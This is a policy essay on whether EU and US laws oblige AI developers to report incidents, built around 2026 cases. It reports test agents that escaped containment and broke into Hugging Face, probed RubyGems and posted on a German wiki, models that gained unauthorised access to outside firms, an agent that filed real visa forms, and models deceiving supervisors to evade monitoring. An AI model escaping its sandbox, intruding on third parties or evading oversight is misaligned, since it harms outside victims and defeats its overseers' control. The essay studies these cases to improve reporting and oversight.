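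- If OpenAI is right, agents downloaded public information from a public website. There was no harm and nothing to report.
- If the researchers are right and the attempt failed, it was a near miss, and OpenAI did not have to file an incident report.
- If the agents succeeded in breaking in, the Code's category for serious breaches might apply, and then it would matter a great deal which model they used.

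Based on the published facts, OpenAI probably didn't have to report this incident. But I put less weight on the company's judgement here than in the Hugging Face case, because outsiders found the incident and OpenAI still couldn't confirm a central part of it four months later.

It is also unclear when OpenAI first knew about RubyGems. One of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but that doesn't show that the team knew where they went. Providers have to look for incidents themselves, so a long delay would be hard to excuse if the AI Office concludes that there was a breach. This time, the Commission can impose fines.

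### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also posted messages to each other on several public websites, including a disused wiki in German. Hennis writes that OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after a Reuters report, and that company officials had reportedly known for weeks.

Sources disagree about which incident OpenAI reported to the Commission. In a second article, Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the wiki, and he doubts that the Act required one. According to Euractiv, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki. Euractiv is the better source, since it had direct answers from the Commission and Hennis runs a training business. Hennis's doubts about whether OpenAI owed a report therefore apply to the wiki and have little bearing on Hugging Face.

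He is right about the wiki. Unwanted messages on an abandoned website are a nuisance, but they are not serious harm to property, nor are they close to any of the other three harms. On the facts OpenAI has confirmed, there was no serious security breach either. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the incident, whichever model the agents were using.

The company seems to accept that some things below the legal threshold are worth knowing. It said its disclosure practices "need to expand", and on 16 September it published further cases of unexpected behaviour and an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

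### Anthropic's incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI informed EU officials of their incidents. Anthropic may have filed a formal report or only briefed the officials.

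The analysis is the same as for Hugging Face, but fewer facts are available. If the models were versions of a Claude model already on sale in the EU, the testing exemption doesn't help Anthropic, and it had to report the intrusions if they were serious. If the models came from a wholly new pre-training run, Anthropic probably didn't have to report. Anthropic also signed the Code, so the five-day limit applied to any serious breach by a released model.

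Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test. Google would have to answer the same two questions.

A later Anthropic case is easier. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. It found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic told the US government about the incident.

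The incident was embarrassing, but it caused none of the four harms and involved no security breach, so Anthropic didn't have to report it to the AI Office, even if the model was on sale in Europe. If the department had processed the applications and refused a real person a visa because of one, it would be less clear whether Anthropic had to report it.

### What the Commission asked in November

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests for information. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the requests on 9 October.

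A second round followed in November. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 25 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both. He refused to say how many incidents they had disclosed. The public therefore can't tell whether the Hugging Face, RubyGems, wiki and Anthropic cases are the whole list or a small part of it.

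Article 55 does not limit reporting to incidents that affect the EU. If a model on sale in France causes a serious breach in Ohio, its provider has to report it. The question about where incidents affected the EU may simply help the Commission decide which cases to pursue first. But it also fits the theory that an escaped model comes under the Act when it affects the EU market, in which case the victim's location would matter a lot.

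Early in December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it had not found either company in breach of the Act.

### Changing one fact at a time

The Hugging Face case shows how the exclusions work if one fact changes and everything else stays the same.

| What changes | Does the company have to report? | Why | What the AI Office can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably yes | A released model took part in a serious breach | Ask questions, evaluate the model, impose a fine |
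| Only a wholly new, unreleased model takes part | Probably not | Article 2(8) exempts the test | Ask whether models on sale have the same weakness |
| The company sells nothing in the EU | No | It is not a provider under Article 55 | Probably nothing |
| Hugging Face stops the agents before they get in | No | A near miss is not a serious incident | Ask questions and check the company's risk assessment |
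| An army runs the test | Disputed | The military exclusion covers systems, not models | Question the provider, but not the army |

**A wholly new model.** This change removes the duty to report the incident, even though Hugging Face would lose the same data and spend the same weeks cleaning up. It is also the most realistic of the four changes, since companies test new models all the time and have the least experience of how they behave. OpenAI might still have to revise its Model Report on Sol, but the revised report would reach the AI Office later than an incident report and contain less about the victim.

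If the company is a start-up in Seattle whose contracts exclude any use in Europe, it has no duty under Article 55, even though Hugging Face has customers in the EU. It could have that duty if it dropped the exclusion or gave the model to staff in Dublin for their daily work.

This version also makes the Commission official's theory look less plausible. If an escape that affects the EU market were enough to make a company a provider there, a company that had never dealt with Europe could become one because its model did something the company didn't want. It would then have to report the incident to the AI Office under a law it had no reason to think applied to it.

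If Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the first attempt, OpenAI would have had a near miss with no harm and no duty to file an incident report, although the Act would still cover Sol. Whether a developer has to report can therefore depend on the victim's defences. The agents would still have tried to break in, and OpenAI's test environment would have been no more secure.

There would probably have been a serious breach under the Code if the agents had gained control of the servers, even if Hugging Face had removed them an hour later and no data had been stolen.

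OpenAI's timeline includes a near miss. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Nobody outside the company had suffered a listed harm, so that episode alone was not reportable. Six weeks later, agents from the same research programme were inside Hugging Face's systems. If the rules had covered near misses, the AI Office might have learned of the problem in June, but only if the team had understood what it was seeing.

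If an army ran the test on its own network, with the same models and the same result, the army would have nothing to report. OpenAI might still have to report Sol's part, because its position would be the same as Anthropic's with Claude at the Pentagon. The case for requiring that report would be weaker if the army belonged to an EU country.

The army's intention matters too. If it was testing the agents and they attacked Hugging Face on their own, something clearly went wrong. If a commander ordered the attack, the agents followed instructions, and it would be hard to call the result an incident or a malfunction of the AI system. In either case, OpenAI would have to find out about the attack before it could report it, and an army that had broken into a civilian company by mistake would have little reason to tell its software supplier.

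## Other reporting duties and proposals to close the gaps

When the AI Act does not require a report, another law may still require one, often from a different organization. If an unreleased model breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer may not have to report anything to the AI Office. The hospital has to tell the data-protection authority about the breach of patient records and the cybersecurity authority about the disruption, but it may not know that a model was responsible.

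### Three EU laws on breaches and cyberattacks

The other main EU laws with reporting duties are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. None of them mentions frontier models.

| | GDPR | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Significant incident at an "essential" or "important" entity | Actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or severe incident affecting its security |
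| **Who reports** | The organisation responsible for the data | The organisation affected | The product's manufacturer |
| **To whom** | National data-protection authority | National incident-response team or other competent authority | National incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| **How fast** | 72 hours | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later |
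| **Pre-release work** | No exemption | No exemption | Mostly outside, because the duty concerns products on the market |
| **Military activity** | Outside, if it concerns defence or national security | Defence and security bodies are outside | Products made exclusively for defence or national security are outside |

The GDPR requires organisations to report personal-data breaches, which include destroying data as well as leaking it. It makes some allowances for scientific research, but doesn't exempt researchers from this duty. If a developer tests an unreleased agent on real customer conversations and the agent posts them online, the developer has to report the breach, even if Article 2(8) exempts the test from the AI Act. If the agent takes another company's data, that company has to report the breach.

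**NIS2** covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. An incident can be significant, and therefore reportable, even if it is only *capable* of causing severe disruption or financial loss, so NIS2 covers some events that would be near misses under the AI Act.

The directive does not list AI developers as such, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider. The Commission's detailed rules for cloud providers treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, so such a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, even if it had never released the model.

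The **Cyber Resilience Act**'s reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, too late to cover the Hugging Face break-in. They cover software that people install, such as a desktop coding agent, but probably not a chatbot that exists only as a website. If an agent in a test breaks into a system through a flaw in commercial software, the software's maker may have to report the flaw.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it, and in that last case it is debatable whether an agent trying to cheat on an evaluation is one. The manufacturer should probably report anyway, because it will rarely know in the first 24 hours who or what was behind the attack.

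The military exclusions depend on who would have to report, not on who caused the harm. If an army's AI agent accidentally gets into a civilian hospital's systems, the army does not have to report it under these laws, but the hospital still has its usual reporting duties.

### The breach without the model

In the earlier example, an agent used only by staff in California erases a hospital's patient records in Ghent. The hospital has to notify the Belgian data-protection authority and, if the disruption is significant, the Belgian cybersecurity authority. The software's manufacturer may also have to report the flaw. All three reports about the break-in could omit the model's name, because the only company that knows about the agent probably has no duty to report it in Europe.

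The Hugging Face case shows how easily this happens. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. If it owed a GDPR notification, and the 72-hour period began no later than that announcement, the deadline passed by 19 July. OpenAI's investigation reached Hugging Face on 20 July. A victim can add information to its notification later, but only if someone provides that information.

A simple improvement would be to add a question to the breach forms about whether an AI agent seems to have been involved, and to require the authority to pass any "yes" to the AI Office. Victims would often answer "don't know", and some would blame AI for an ordinary hacker's attack, but the answers would still give the Office a few leads that it doesn't have now.

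### The single entry point is stuck

The Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies file these reports through one EU-wide entry point run by ENISA. That would help a hospital that currently fills in several forms during a crisis.

The proposal has not become law. Member state governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they instead want a national entry point in each country, plus an information point at EU level.

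Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its position. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps there were still far apart in early October. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks after a split in the largest group, the EPP.

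Even the original version would not have fixed the problem of the missing model. It combined cybersecurity and data-protection reporting but left serious-incident reporting under the AI Act unchanged. The Commission also wanted to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. That would spare companies much trivial paperwork, but a small intrusion by a test agent might then not be reported to any authority. For now, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

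### California and New York

Most frontier developers are American, so they might have to report an incident to California authorities even when EU law does not require it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote to resemble California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the New York definitions, and California's are much the same. These events count:

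- Somebody steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that the model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one of several specified ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

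California also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The duty applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^25 operations (a presumption) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
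| **Does the model have to be on the market?** | Yes, on the better reading | No | No |
| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the state's financial regulator |

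New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the statute as published by the New York State Senate. The second trigger means a developer can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

The American laws are clearer than the AI Act about internal use. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 has a similar rule. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

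Kwon and Casper point out, however, that these summaries don't include the underlying evaluation data and that nobody independently verifies them. Both laws also call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term.

### Why California heard nothing about Hugging Face

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That looks right, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

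The AI Act can require a report when one person is seriously hurt, but probably not if the model is wholly new and unreleased. California's rules apply whether or not the model has been released, but a model can break into dozens of servers without triggering a report. A break-in by an unreleased model that injures nobody, which is the most likely result of a failed safety test, can therefore fall outside both reporting requirements.

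In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A rich company may be asking for rules its competitors can't afford. Darren Kimura, an AI company chief executive, made roughly this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The concern is fair for monitoring and security, since OpenAI says that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays". It is much weaker for reporting, because writing to the state after an agent has broken into another company costs very little.

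Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and the state announced next steps in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A governor's order can't change the definition of an incident, because that definition is in the statute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists getting the government sufficient information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

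### Would the AI Office get the American reports?

California's officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). That list includes no foreign authority, so a report would not normally reach one.

New York has more freedom to share reports. Its office may pass them to "other governmental entities at its discretion", as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. On a generous reading this includes a European regulator, though nothing obliges New York to tell one. Even sharing between American states is at an early stage. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial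 regulators for this.

Both states also exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so the AI Office can't get copies through a public-records request. It could ask the company whether it has filed anything in the United States, and a provider covered by the Act would have to answer truthfully.

The Commission recognises the problem. According to Uuk, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in November that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. The EU is raising AI rules in the G7, the G20 and the UN. An agreement limited to exchanging incident reports would be easier to reach than a global pact, and arguably more useful to the people who read the reports.

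### Going to the AI Office as a whistleblower

An employee who knows about an unreported incident can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report it. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It forbids retaliation against people who report a breach they learned of through their work, including contractors and former staff, and it covers reports made directly to an EU body.

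The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, and an incident that the AI Act exempts is not a breach. Suppose an engineer in Dublin reports that an unreleased model broke into a hospital's computer systems during a test, and the AI Office concludes that Article 2(8) covers the test. The directive should still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applied. Those grounds shouldn't be hard to show, given how much lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models.

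Her colleague in San Francisco is in a weaker position. European employment protection will hardly help against a Californian employer, and SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a regulator in Brussels. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers SB 53 protects. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

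Reporting on defence work is harder still, because the directive leaves national security to the member states and an engineer who sends classified details to the AI Office may be committing a crime.

Whistleblowing can correct a company's bad decision about an incident the Act covers. It is a poor substitute for a reporting duty where the Act imposes none, because it depends on one person taking a serious risk over something that may have been lawful.

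### Guidance on internal use

The quickest reform would be for the Commission to explain how the Act treats models that a company uses only in-house, since this needs no new legislation. The Commission would ideally clarify when a trial becomes real use, whether use "in the Union" depends on the location of the user or the server, and whether the exception for purely internal processes can ever cover a model with systemic risk.

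The American experience suggests that the first of these is the most important to get right. SB 53 expressly mentions internal use but does not make clear what "extensively" means. A workable rule might treat the trial as over once staff rely on the model's output for work they would otherwise have done themselves. Companies would object that researchers constantly use half-finished tools in this way, and that a strict rule would classify every useful prototype as a deployed system. One answer is to apply the test only to models above the systemic-risk threshold, which few research groups train.

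Guidance can't change the Act or bind the Court of Justice, and it wouldn't help with a model that only staff in California can use. It would still be useful because it would give companies less room to choose the interpretation that suits them.

### A duty to report near misses

The AI Act differs most from what researchers recommend in its treatment of near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Their working definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. They place two stages before an incident, first a *hazard*, which is a flaw in the system, and then a *situation*, in which the outside world is exposed to that flaw.

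In those terms, Article 3(49) covers only the last stage, harm. The episode in late May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, was at least a situation.

Over-reporting is a serious concern. Developers run huge numbers of tests in which they try to make a model misbehave, and if they had to report each attempt, the reports would overwhelm the roughly forty people in the AI Office's safety unit. EU lawmakers have been cautious about over-reporting before. The Commission's original NIS2 proposal would have required organisations to report serious cyber threats that could have led to an incident, but the final directive made such reports voluntary.

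A duty would therefore have to be narrow. OpenAI's wording for California is a decent starting point, because its test is what the conduct could have done to outsiders. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, and also the RubyGems episode if the researchers are right that agents tried to exploit a flaw. It would exclude the messages on the German wiki and the visa forms. It would also exclude a model that repeatedly deceives its own supervisors but harms no outsider, so a European version should also include California's deception rule.

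The Commission could add near-miss reporting to a revised Code of Practice, but this would bind only signatories, and only for models the Act already covers. Requiring everyone to report near misses would take an amendment to the Act.

### Confidential voluntary reports

Aviation gets much of its safety information from people who volunteer it. According to Wei and Heim, the American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft reached the regulator's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%, so having an additional channel both brought in more reports and improved the descriptions of incidents already known.

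The AI Office also imposes fines, which creates a difficulty for the EU. Wei and Heim found that systems for learning from accidents and systems for punishing them rarely work well when combined, because people don't volunteer information to somebody who may penalise them for it. The Office's "collaborative" approach reduces this problem, but the Office can still impose fines.

A body without that power would be a better host. ENISA is one candidate, since it already handles sensitive reports about software flaws. The scheme would have to promise that nobody can use a voluntary report as the basis for a fine, and state that such a report doesn't replace one required under Article 55. Otherwise a company could report its worst incidents through the voluntary scheme instead.

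Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. Regulators, victims and smaller developers have no part in this arrangement among competitors.

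The main objection here is that reports could leak. A good report on how an agent escaped from a test environment also shows how to get another one out. The Cyber Resilience Act sensibly handles the same problem by letting an authority delay passing on a notification for security reasons. A first report could also describe only the type of failure and leave the technical method for a secure meeting.

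I suspect voluntary reporting would produce plenty of information about minor failures and very little about embarrassing ones. It would be useful alongside a reporting duty but should not replace one.

### Duties that begin with capability

The biggest gap in incident reporting concerns harm caused by an entirely new model before its release. Guidance cannot close this gap, so lawmakers would have to start the reporting duty when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

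The AI Act already requires providers to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Lawmakers could make incident reporting duties begin at the same point and add an exception to Articles 2(8) and 3(63). SB 53 is a precedent, since its reporting duty does not depend on a model's release.

A trigger based on tested capabilities would be more precise than one based on computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's own threshold for autonomous, sophisticated cyberattacks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. OpenAI paused some of its internal work on the model. Under a capability trigger, the duty would have started no later than the day of the announcement.

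But the company runs those tests, and it could postpone them or set the threshold high. Computing power is a cruder measure but much harder to dispute. It also misses some risks, since smaller developers and models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, according to the findings of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The best option is probably to use whichever trigger comes first.

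Researchers would object that the Act was not supposed to regulate laboratory research. But the burden is small if lawmakers make only incident reporting start earlier and leave the documentation duties as they are. Very few universities could train a model above the threshold anyway.

A better objection is that the EU's competence is limited. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. That basis fits quite well when the Act is applied early to a model that a company intends to sell in Europe, but it is harder to defend applying the Act to a Californian prototype that nobody will ever sell, even if the prototype has broken into a server in the EU. The Commission would also struggle to enforce the rule against a company with no staff, customers or assets in the EU.

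### A separate channel for defence

Lawmakers are unlikely to bring military systems into the AI Act, but a separate reporting channel for them might be possible. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps three reporting systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Users with different secrets can report through separate channels, and information about some failures can still be shared more widely.

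The useful information about a defence AI incident is usually the fault itself. A stadium that buys the same face-matching software as an army needs to know about its bugs, but not where the army used it. Each defence ministry could keep its own classified incident register and send a stripped-down description of the fault to the supplier, and to the AI Office if a frontier model was involved.

Governments would worry that even a stripped-down report reveals which systems they depend on and how those systems fail. That is reasonable in wartime, and the EU can't compel them to take the risk, but it can attach conditions to its own funding. The European Defence Fund could require recipients to keep incident records and tell civilian buyers about known faults, though this would cover only the projects it funds.
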